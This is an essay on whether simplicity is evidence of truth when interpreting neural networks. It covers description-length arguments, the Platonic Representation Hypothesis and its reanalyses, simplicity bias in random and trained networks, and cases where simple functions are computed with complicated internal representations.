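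Suppose someone trains a network to give 1,000 people's birthdays from their names, and the birthdays fall at random over 365 days. Each birthday takes log₂ 365 ≈ 8.51 bits, so all of them take about 8,500 bits. A network that answers every question correctly must hold that much information, and so must an interpretation that lets a reader recover all the answers. By the same counting as before, fewer than one such list in 2⁹⁹ has a description at least 100 bits shorter.

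Allowing some errors does not help much. An interpretation that may get 100 of the 1,000 birthdays wrong still needs about

8.51 − 0.47 − 0.85 = 7.19 bits per person,

or 7,190 bits in all. The first deduction is the saving from not saying which answers are wrong, and the second is the saving from not correcting them.

It may well be true that this network looks up each date in a stored table, but a reader given only that short description would also need the table to predict any of the birthdays. A researcher who has the training data can supply the table, but most of the description is then in that data rather than in the short sentence.

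Even in this example, if two interpretations both contain the full list, the one without unnecessary machinery may be the better bet. But we shouldn't expect a faithful interpretation to be short, even though physical laws are simple. Ordinary networks probably contain both kinds of material. For example, a language model learns grammar, which compresses well, and also many names and dates, which don't. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that networks may have memorised certain answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics.

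### Does success require a model of the world?

To support the second premise, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made about science. Putnam held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's accurate predictions about new cases would likewise be a miracle if its representations did not correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world.

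Arguments of this form can neglect base rates, which is a well-known problem. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 networks model the world, and that all 100 predict well. If 5% of the other 9,900 (495 networks) also predict well by some shortcut, a network that predicts well has only a 17% chance (100 out of 595) of modelling the world. These numbers are invented, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer to a later formal version of the argument that avoids the fallacy. Still, anyone who applies the argument to networks needs some idea of how common successful shortcuts are.

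Training makes this harder to judge. It adjusts the weights until the predictions succeed, so success on the training data needs no further explanation. The argument therefore rests on success on new data, which does need explaining. But a shortcut can also work on new data from the same source. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass behind them will do well on new photographs as long as those also show cows in fields.

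### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If networks succeed by modelling the same world, different networks should represent it in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture and whether they learn from text or images.

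Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the main test in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The researcher gives 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each picture, she finds the ten others that produce the most similar activations in the vision model. She does the same for its caption in the language model, then counts how many of the ten neighbours match. The score is the average proportion that match. Huh and colleagues found that the score rose as the language models got better. For one pair of models, Koepke and colleagues obtained 0.135, or between one and two matching neighbours in ten on average, where chance would give about 0.01.

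Other work suggests the same. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) describes architecture, training and input type as having minimal influence on the final representation, and mentions similar evidence from comparisons with the brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) also predicts from the hypothesis that, if brains share the same model of reality, larger and more competent networks should resemble them more closely.

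The evidence looks weaker after two reanalyses. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which bigger networks can get higher similarity scores without being any more alike. The first comes from width. Many measures compare every dimension of one representation with every dimension of the other, and small chance correlations add up. For two unrelated representations with d₁ and d₂ uncorrelated dimensions of unit variance, measured on n inputs, the expected sum of the squared covariances is

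d₁d₂ / (n − 1),

when one might have expected something near zero. The second comes from depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks offer 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the data so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. They count only the part of a score that exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. After this correction, the convergence in measures of overall geometry largely disappears. Networks still agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that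 the measures in this contrast differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so it's not obvious how to interpret the result.

Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the agreement about neighbours is very detailed. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, two models may choose the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars to choose from, for example, a vision model may pick one in the same pose while a language model picks one of the same make. Pairs of models that work with the same kind of input kept stable scores as the collection grew, so the measure itself probably didn't cause the drop. The score also stayed stable across kinds of input when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the collection. At the largest size, chance would give a score below one in a million, so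 0.008 still reflects real agreement, but about broad categories. The improvement with better language models also levelled off among recent ones.

This gives the second premise some support. Networks with very different inputs form similar broad categories, and an interpretation such as "this direction represents Arabic script" is roughly that broad. But the similarity may come from the data as much as from the world, since people wrote the captions and chose the pictures. Convergence also doesn't imply simplicity, because two networks can converge on a very complicated representation. Even a network that models the world perfectly would have simple representations only if the relevant part of the world were simple and the network encoded it simply.

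### Full access and no noise

Researchers have far better access to a trained network than to nature, though the transfer argument treats the two much alike. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know a network's weights and architecture, can compute its output for any input, and can intervene on any part of it as precisely as they like. They compare such researchers to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move each atom at will.

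Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, change the method of choosing interpretations for this reason. They start from the principle of minimum description length, which tells a scientist to choose the model M that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M),

the bits needed to state the model plus the bits needed to recover the data D once one has it. For interpretability, the first term becomes the length of the interpretation and the second becomes the length of the corrections that would turn it into an exact account of what the network does. With noisy data it makes sense to add the two terms, because some of the corrections only describe noise and a longer model that captured them would be no better. With a network, every correction marks something the interpretation got wrong. Gauderis and colleagues therefore separate the terms. They fix the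 largest error they will accept and look for the least complex interpretation within that limit. The limit applies to each component that the interpretation covers, so getting the network's final output right is not enough.

Suppose one interpretation takes 12 bits and has an error of 30%, another takes 20 bits and has an error of 4%, and a third takes 400 bits and has no error. With a limit of 5%, the method chooses the 20-bit interpretation, and with a limit of 1%, it chooses the 400-bit one. Both limits exclude the 12-bit interpretation, even though it is the shortest.

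The user sets the limit, and a sensible choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs a closer match than someone who only wants to steer the network roughly. With a limit of 5%, the method selects the 20-bit interpretation over the 400-bit one, even though the researcher knows the longer one is more accurate. The preference for the shorter one therefore can't rest on a belief that it is closer to the truth.

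Access also removes the main premise of the overfitting defence, which is that measurements contain errors. Akaike's correction is needed because a flexible curve follows those errors. Running a network twice on the same input gives the same activation, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. So a complicated curve that passes closer to the measured activations than a simple one is also closer to what the network does on those inputs.

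### Samples of inputs

Chance matters again when researchers generalise over inputs. A circuit is supposed to explain how the network performs a task on a whole population of prompts, but researchers can test only some of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) therefore treats finding a circuit as estimating each component's average importance from a finite sample.

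Suppose a component's true average effect is 0.10, the threshold for including it in the circuit is 0.12, and the effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.05, so about a third of such samples would wrongly put the component in the circuit. Over 10,000 prompts the standard error is 0.005, and the mistake almost never happens. Searching through many components also produces false positives. If a researcher applies a test with a 1% false-alarm rate to 5,000 irrelevant neurons, it will pick out about 50 of them by chance. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in the field, warns that interpretations may overfit to specific inputs, and suggests that statisticians develop corrections for this kind of screening.

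A weaker form of the overfitting defence therefore still gives some reason to distrust an elaborate circuit inferred from a few dozen prompts. But unlike a biologist with a rare fossil, the researcher can usually generate more prompts, and the penalty for complexity should shrink as the sample grows.

Some of the variation isn't sampling error. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separate the changes caused by drawing a new batch of similar prompts from those caused by rephrasing the prompts. Their improved method substantially reduces the first kind. They trace the second kind to the model itself, because prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. If they are right, insisting on one small circuit for the whole task would ignore a real difference.

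*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a case that favours the simpler account. When token frequencies in the inputs changed but the task stayed the same, discovery methods found circuits with different structures that carried out the same computation. A researcher who took each circuit for a separate mechanism would have counted too many. Both results may be correct, since rephrasing a prompt is a bigger change than using different words in the same template. Researchers have to check what the circuits compute to tell the two situations apart, because a general preference for simplicity can't distinguish them.

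### Predictions about inputs nobody has tried

Even with no noise, two interpretations can make the same predictions for every input tested so far and different predictions for the next. This is Harman's problem again, but for a network it is often easy to solve, because a researcher who wants to know what happens at X = 5 can run the network on that input. The network will behave tomorrow as it does today unless somebody changes its weights, so Hume's worry that the future may not resemble the past hardly arises.

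His worry about unobserved cases remains, because there are far too many inputs to test. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a finding that the well-known circuit for indirect objects fails systematically on some harmless inputs, so it would have been wrong to expect the pattern to continue on them.

MacKay's penalty on flexible hypotheses still applies to interpretations of a trained network. Suppose a researcher switches off five components, one at a time, and each removal either raises or lowers the probability of the correct answer. One interpretation predicts the direction of all five changes. Another gives each of the 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns the same probability. If the predicted pattern appears, the result favours the first interpretation by 32 to 1, even though the experiment contains no noise.

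Access to the weights can remove this penalty too. If a supporter of the second interpretation works out the five directions from the weights before anyone runs the experiment, both interpretations give the result a probability of 1, and the second is not penalized for being longer. The penalty therefore applies to whatever a researcher can still adjust after seeing the results. A scientist studying nature often has to set a parameter by fitting it to the results, whereas one studying a network can sometimes read it off the weights or calculate it from them.

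### The complete computational trace

Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a network's computational trace, the complete record of its arithmetic on one input, amounts to a formal proof that the network gives its output for that input. For GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights, the trace would contain roughly 250 million multiplications and additions for each token.

This is compatible with the view that simplicity is a sign of truth. A long hypothesis can start with a very low prior probability and still be accepted on decisive evidence, and here the evidence is as decisive as it could be. But the trace does show that we don't need a simplicity prior to judge a description of what happened on one input, because we can check the arithmetic directly.

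Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate the trace against all the explanatory virtues on their list, which are properties they take as signs that an explanation is true. The trace fails on simplicity. It also fails on unification, because it treats every input separately, and on fruitfulness, because it makes no new predictions.

The last two complaints apply only when traces are taken one at a time. Together, the weights and the instructions for running the network cover every input and predict every output exactly. For GPT-2 small, this description takes about 2 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. That is much shorter than a collection of traces for all possible inputs, but hardly anyone would accept it as an interpretation, because the researcher had it before she started. The remaining complaint, that a person can't take it in, is about usefulness.

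The trace and a short interpretation can both be true. "The network adds the two numbers" describes an algorithm, and the trace describes one run of the arithmetic that carries it out. A researcher who reports the algorithm is choosing a level of description, and she need not think the trace is less likely to be correct. Simplicity could count as evidence only between interpretations that conflict, such as the two contradictory mechanisms that different teams proposed for the same model.

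### Is simplicity a sign of truth in interpretability?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think simplicity counts as evidence, so researchers who interpret networks should value it. They name it one of the three virtues that matter most when choosing between explanations, along with fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

The support for this claim comes almost entirely from the philosophy of science. It consists of Thomas Kuhn's list of virtues, which includes simplicity, work by White, MacKay and Swinburne in favour of simplicity, and Samuel Schindler's detailed defence of its link with truth. These sources don't all help in the same way. Kuhn presented his list as the values scientists share when they choose theories, and he doubted that successive theories come ever closer to the truth. MacKay's argument carries over to a trained network as long as an interpretation leaves something open, as it does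 with the five components.

Swinburne's principle would carry over unchanged, because a principle we know without observation should hold for networks as well as planets. Sober's objection to it carries over too. The principle also applies only when two explanations are otherwise equally good, and a researcher with full access to a network can often find an experiment that distinguishes them.

White's argument is weaker in some cases. In the numerical version, the simple hypothesis beats each complex rival because nobody has a reason to single out any one rival. But the researcher who interprets the birthday network can look at the training data, which gives her a reason to single one out. She should give most of her credence to the very complicated hypothesis that the network has stored the list it was trained on.

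Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the value of simplicity by comparing Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the planets move on epicycles around the Earth, with a Copernican account in which they orbit the sun in ellipses. They say that both could fit the data and that we should prefer the second because it is simpler. However, Copernicus himself used circles and epicycles, and Kepler introduced the ellipses later. The comparison with interpretability is also imperfect because a researcher can change any activation in a network and run it again, whereas early astronomers could not move a planet to see what would happen.

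In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give another argument for believing an interpretation, which I find stronger. They apply the no-miracles argument a second time, to the interpretation itself. If an interpretation successfully predicts the relevant information in the activations at each layer, and the activations respond to interventions as representations should, it would be a strange coincidence if the interpretation were badly wrong about how the network works. This argument doesn't rely on simplicity, so a long interpretation can pass the test as well as a short one.

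That argument assumes that there is one correct, idealised explanation of a network in terms of the structures it learned. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these levels is real. SAEs likewise divide a representation more or less finely depending on their settings, and Williams and colleagues see no reason to assume that one of these divisions must be the true one. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, an interpretation can still be false, for example if it wrongly predicts the effect of an intervention. But when several decompositions all predict the effects correctly, we can't use simplicity to tell which of them is true.

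Sober looked for particular facts about biology that would justify preferring simple hypotheses there, and this kind of reason would transfer most easily to a trained network. If training usually arrives at simple functions, a simple hypothesis about what a network computes deserves a higher prior, whether or not the rest of nature is simple.

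## Do neural networks tend to learn simple functions?

The first evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions comes from untrained networks. Before training, a network's weights are random, but it still computes a function from inputs to outputs. That function is simple far more often than it would be if every possible function were equally likely. Researchers call this a simplicity bias, and use the same term for training's tendency to arrive at simple functions. If trained networks also favor simple functions, that is the kind of local fact that Sober and Norton wanted in place of a general rule.

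### From parameters to functions

A network's parameters are its weights and the constants it adds to its weighted sums. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the parameters to the function the network computes. Many settings produce the same function, and some functions have many more settings than others. Let P(f) be the probability that randomly drawn parameters produce the function f.

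A single artificial neuron is small enough to work out exactly. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c > 0

and 0 otherwise. Two inputs make four input patterns, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. If w₁, w₂ and c are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the neuron outputs 1 on all four patterns about 28% of the time, and 0 on all four another 28%. It computes "x₁ and x₂" only 1.5% of the time. With an even spread, each function would get 6.25%.

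The difference arises because some functions constrain the parameters more than others. A large enough positive c makes the output always 1. For "and", c has to be negative, and the two weights must outweigh it together but not individually. Few random draws meet all of these conditions.

Even here, a function's simplicity does not determine its probability. "x₁ or x₂" is about as simple as "x₁ and x₂", but it comes up nearly three times as often. "Exactly one of x₁ and x₂" is also short to state, but its probability is zero because no setting of the three parameters produces it.

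### The coding-theorem bound

For larger networks, Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, published in Nature Communications in 2025, rely on a bound that Dingle and colleagues proposed in 2018 for a wide range of input-output maps. Roughly,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b).

Here K(f) is a computable proxy for the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and the constants a and b depend on the map but not on f.

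The bound is based on the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory. Suppose a short program can list all the functions together with their probabilities. One can then give each function f a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so a function with probability 1/1,000 gets about 10 bits. The program and the code word together describe f completely. The shortest description of f therefore cannot be much longer than log₂(1/P(f)) bits, which means that a probable function cannot be very complex.

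We can't conclude from the bound alone that a particular simple function is likely, or even that it is likelier than a particular complex one. With a = 1 and b = 0, a 20-bit function has a probability of at most about one in a million, and a 100-bit function at most about 10⁻³⁰. But the 20-bit function's probability may be far below its limit, as it is for "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" in the case of the single neuron.

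### Boolean functions of seven inputs

To find the probabilities, Mingard and colleagues studied functions with seven inputs and one output, each 0 or 1 (first released as the preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, 2023). Seven inputs make 2⁷ = 128 input patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions.

One can write each function as a string of 128 bits, with one output per input in a fixed order. The researchers measured the string's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is related to file compression methods. The measure scans the string and counts how often a new sequence of bits appears, so a string of 128 zeros scores very low and a string of coin tosses scores high. They report that other complexity measures give similar results.

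Their main network had ten layers of 40 neurons. They drew its parameters 100 million times from a normal distribution and recorded which function the network computed each time. They repeated this with standard deviations from 1 to 8. This kind of network is in what physicists call an ordered regime when its weights are small and a chaotic one when they are larger, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Changing the standard deviation therefore let them change the simplicity bias without changing the architecture, which had mostly not been possible in earlier studies.

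At a standard deviation of 1, P(f) fell roughly as 2^(−K). The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, since most strings are complex. The two trends cancel:

2^K functions × 2^(−K) each ≈ the same total for every K.

A random network in the ordered regime is thus about as likely to compute a function at one level of complexity as at another. Any one simple function is far more probable than any one complex function, but this does not mean that the network usually computes something simple.

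In the chaotic regime, at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of these simple functions had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and nearly all random networks computed complex ones. A slight weakening of the bias has a large effect. If P(f) falls as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability of functions with K = 120 is about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times that of functions with K = 20.

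### From random networks to trained ones

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 patterns until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance on the test patterns. When the target function was simple, the ordered network did well and the chaotic one did significantly worse. The ordered network typically learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic one typically learned a function more complex than the target.

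On very complex targets both networks did poorly, and the ordered network's advantage shrank, as the no-free-lunch theorems would lead one to expect.

These results fit a Bayesian account in which P(f) is the prior and functions that disagree with the training data are ruled out. A function that is wrong on 10% of patterns has roughly a 0.9⁶⁴, or 0.1%, chance of agreeing with 64 training examples. The prior determines the relative probabilities of the functions that remain. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the measured prior by the chance of agreeing with the training examples, and the product closely matched the complexities of the functions that the trained networks had learned.

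The match is some evidence that, in this setting, the training method itself has little effect on which of the functions that fit the data the network learns. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on small batches of examples. An earlier comparison from the same research group found that, to a first approximation, SGD reaches each function as often as drawing parameters at random and keeping those that fit the data.

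Results were similar on real images. Networks with larger initial weights made more errors on new images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When the researchers replaced a quarter or half of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the difference between networks with strong and weak simplicity biases shrank. These networks are too large for the Bayesian calculation, so this evidence relies on an analogy with the smaller system.

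### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also appear to have a simplicity bias. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews studies in which transformers had a stronger bias than LSTMs, an older architecture for text, and in which models similar to BERT, an early Google language model, learned simple functions before more complex ones.

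Several of these studies measure simplicity by sensitivity, meaning how readily the output changes when one input symbol changes. By this measure, a function with a short description can still be complex. For example, whether a string contains an odd number of ones takes one short sentence to define, but changing any single bit changes the answer. According to the same review, Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that transformers find sensitive functions like this hard to learn, so functions with short descriptions are not always easy for transformers to learn.

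A theorem by Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives a more direct connection to description length, though for an unusual kind of network. It concerns looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers over and over, with weights that can take only a fixed set of values. For very complex functions, the smallest total weight that can produce f is proportional to

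K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the true Kolmogorov complexity. If the shortest program for a function has about a million bits, the network needs roughly 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest allowed size. This matters because developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step of training. With a suitable amount of weight decay, the best possible solution to the training problem compresses the data nearly as well as the most probable hypothesis under Solomonoff's prior.

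The theorem is about the best possible solution, and Musat doesn't claim that training finds it. He also looked for a result about random weights like the one for Boolean functions, and obtained partial negative results. As the network grows without limit, independent random draws either almost never give small total weights or almost always give a network that never outputs anything. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still lead to a usable prior over programs.

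As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured P(f) for a full-sized language model. Doing so would be very hard, because nobody can write out such a model's answers to every possible text as a string and compress it. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds to the one the network starts with. The case for a simplicity bias in language models therefore rests on smaller experiments and on theory about idealised networks.

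### Parameter volume and description length

P(f) measures how much of parameter space a function takes up. In the Boolean experiments this volume was closely related to description length, but it needn't be in general. The classical theory that connects Bayesian inference with description length assumes that different parameter settings always give different predictions, but in neural networks many settings give the same predictions.

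Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with such models. Near the best parameters, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ,

where the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that more settings do nearly as well. If a model has d parameters and all of them matter in the ordinary way, λ = d/2. With two parameters, one of which has no effect, λ is 1/2 instead of 1. More complicated redundancy can lower it further.

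Simplicity in this sense depends on error tolerance as well as length. If a computer occasionally misreads a program's symbols, a symbol that the program needs can add as much as 1/2 to λ. In one worked example, a symbol that the computer can misread once without changing the program's output adds at most 1/3. Two programs of equal length that predict equally well can therefore have different posterior probabilities, because one tolerates more errors.

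Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, partly restore the connection with description length. They prove that, for models of this kind, there is a code whose description of n data points is longer than the ideal by about λ log n. For a million data points, the excess is about 20 bits when λ is 1 and about 10 bits when λ is 1/2. However, the code gives the shortest descriptions to the hypotheses that take up the most parameter volume, so a network's most probable functions must have short descriptions in it, however long their descriptions would be in English or Python.

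They also tested the idea on language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using copies saved at different stages of training. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by a fixed amount. Over much of training, the number of rounding levels a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated λ. Both increased during training, so these models became more complex as they learned. The estimates of λ depend on the settings of the method, and nobody knows the true values for models of this size.

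### How training changes the bias

The effects of initialization can survive training, so the bias of a random network may still matter in a trained one. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of different sizes. With SGD, small steps and batches of 128 images, every classifier reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. In a separate run, training for 5,000 passes through the data left the gap almost unchanged.

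The gap was only 4.3 percentage points with Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size for each weight. The gap disappeared with a standard, well-tuned version of SGD, which includes larger steps and weight decay, and the networks reached 94.2% accuracy on test images.

The results from Das and colleagues show that we cannot assume a measurement on random networks applies to a trained network without knowing how it was trained. They do not show that training removes the simplicity bias, because the study measured accuracy rather than the complexity of the learned functions. Weight decay may even strengthen the bias, if Musat's theorem is a guide. The bias also depends on the architecture. In the Boolean experiments, larger initial weights weakened it in networks with one common activation function (the operation each neuron applies to its total input) but had almost no effect with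 another.

### People and networks choosing between hypotheses

A network can also have a different kind of simplicity preference, for simpler hypotheses when it chooses between them. In one experiment, 202 people saw ten scattered dots and two shapes, and had to say which shape the dots came from. The more complex shape can come closer to the dots simply because it covers more places, so the best strategy corrects for this, much as MacKay's penalty does. People corrected for it, though not always by the right amount. The researchers also trained fifty neural networks on the same task, and these came close to the ideal correction.

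The researchers then changed the task to picking whichever shape was closer, which requires no correction. A new group of 201 people still favoured the simpler shape. New networks trained on this version had almost no such preference.

This doesn't contradict the Boolean results, because a network can compute a simple function, such as "pick the closer shape", that doesn't favour simple shapes. But it does mean that a network's bias toward simple functions is no reason to expect it to reason by Occam's razor. By contrast, *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) found that transformers whose training included tasks of several levels of complexity consistently identified the simplest hypothesis sufficient for the examples they were given. In both cases the preference appeared when the training tasks rewarded it.

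### What a researcher can expect

Suppose two hypotheses about a network that fits its training data agree on every input tested, but one continues the pattern and the other adds an exception for certain untested inputs. The Boolean results are a reason to consider the first more likely, especially when the researcher cannot test all of those inputs. They don't give exact odds for a large model, because the relation P(f) ≈ 2^(−K) comes from small networks and is only approximate even there.

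This expectation also depends on the data. The network that memorised 1,000 random birthdays has to compute a complex function to fit its training set, however strong its bias towards simplicity. The bias could only affect its answers for names not on the list. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of networks on many scientific problems is a sign that those problems have simple structure. This would support the first premise of the transfer argument for that kind of data.

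All of this concerns what the network outputs. P(f) counts every parameter setting that produces f, however the network computes it, so we can't tell from a high P(f) whether a network adds numbers or looks up their sums in a table.

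## Does a simple function imply simple internal representations?

A network can compute a very simple function with as much internal machinery as it has room for. A ReLU unit, a common kind of artificial neuron, outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units are enough to copy a number:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

A network can compute the function f(x) = x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For x = 3 the two terms are 3 and 0, which gives 3, and for x = −3 they are 0 and 3, which gives −3. If we add two more units that both compute ReLU(5x + 2), and the output layer adds one and subtracts the other, the network still outputs x. Someone could add a thousand such pairs, with other numbers in place of 5 and 2, and comparing inputs with outputs would not reveal them.

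Duplicates are easy to spot in the weights, but the extra units need not be duplicates. The network

½[ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)]

also computes x, because the first two terms make x − 1 and the last two make x + 1. All four units are different, and each is active on some inputs.

So a simple function does not imply a simple internal representation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two representations can be equivalent in everything we observe and still give different results when somebody intervenes. In the network with the extra pairs, both copies of ReLU(5x + 2) output 7 when x = 1. If a researcher switches off the copy that the output layer adds, the output drops from 1 to −6, which nobody would expect if they interpreted the network as copying its input. The minimality test for circuits keeps any component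 whose removal changes performance in some setting, so all 2,000 superfluous units pass.

A defender of simplicity can accept that a network could compute a simple function in a needlessly complicated way, but reply that training doesn't produce such networks. We can't settle this by appealing to the bias toward simple functions, which concerns only outputs, so we have to look inside trained networks.

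### Two networks that draw the same skull

Users of the website Picbreeder bred pictures by choosing parents from a set of 15, and the site produced mutated offspring. A small neural network generated each picture by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. The picture therefore shows the whole function the network computes, and researchers can make a similar image of any hidden neuron by plotting its activation at every position.

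One of these networks draws a roughly symmetrical skull. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) converted this network into an ordinary layered one. They then trained a second network with the same layered architecture, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull, and the two skulls look identical.

Two networks, one bred through selection and one trained, can produce the same picture of a skull with different internal representations. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the face consist of unrelated patches through all 12 hidden layers, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight can open the skull's mouth or make it wink in the bred network, but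 only distorts the picture in the trained one.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the information behind one concept is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that ought to vary separately affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each regularity and separate mechanisms for independent regularities. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce fractured entangled representations.

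The trained network may have an order that isn't visible in single neurons, as superposition would suggest. To check this, the researchers redrew its activations along the directions in which they vary most, which showed only slightly more order. They also changed weights along random directions, a test that doesn't favour any particular set of axes. The bred network's skull still changed in sensible ways, while the trained network's skull still fell apart. A more complicated recoding of the activations might reveal some order, but the representation would be simple only for someone who had that recoding.

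Kumar and colleagues also trained networks with only ReLU units. Neurons in these networks showed skull shapes overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancelled out by the output layer, so training had produced something close to the cancelling units described above.

These networks are very small, and the main comparison covers only three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple). Learning to draw a single picture also puts little pressure on a network to find general principles. The bred networks are unusual too, because people had selected their ancestors over many generations, and symmetry appeared long before anything resembling a skull. Gradient descent may not be the only cause of fractured representations, since an earlier experiment that used the same evolutionary method to match a fixed target picture also produced bloated networks. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity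 Regime* (2026) reports that interpretable features and reusable circuits appear only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity, so architecture probably matters as well. The skull results show that a network can reproduce a regular target almost perfectly without using its regularity internally, but they don't establish how common fractured representations are.

Two networks with the same outputs but different internal representations can behave differently after further training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared networks that compute the absolute value |x|. They built some by hand so that one weight sets the slope on both sides of zero, and trained others from scratch. They then repeatedly retrained each network toward a new slope and back again, using only positive inputs. The hand-built networks kept the original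 function on negative inputs much better than the others did.

An orderly representation may still differ from the one a researcher expects. Lehman and Stanley point out that between −1 and 1, |x| matches part of a repeating triangle wave. A network could represent either pattern in a unified way, and the two would generalise differently outside that range.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Children learn one procedure for adding numbers of any size. *Arithmetic without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) found that several language models instead did arithmetic with a collection of partial rules, rather than a general algorithm or a table of memorised answers. Individual neurons responded to patterns, such as an operand falling within a certain range, and each raised the probability of the answers that fitted its pattern. Together these rules accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

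A 2025 study of one of Anthropic's Claude models shows how partial rules can combine. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated that the sum was about 92, while another computed the last digit, using the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

Each of these rules is simple, but the full list can be far longer than a description of addition. A researcher who interprets one neuron at a time would collect many short interpretations and might wrongly conclude that the whole mechanism has a short description.

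*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a more orderly account. It reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposes that the models add by combining positions on it. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a neuron that responds to one stretch of a helix would appear to implement a rule about a range of numbers. If so, part of the apparent disorder comes from describing the mechanism one neuron at a time.

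A similar puzzle arises with a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, which computes simple information in a complicated way. Its activations encode the state of the board, but as Kumar and colleagues recount, later analysis found that the network updates its representation of the board with many local rules. One of them applies only when a player has just moved to square A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied.

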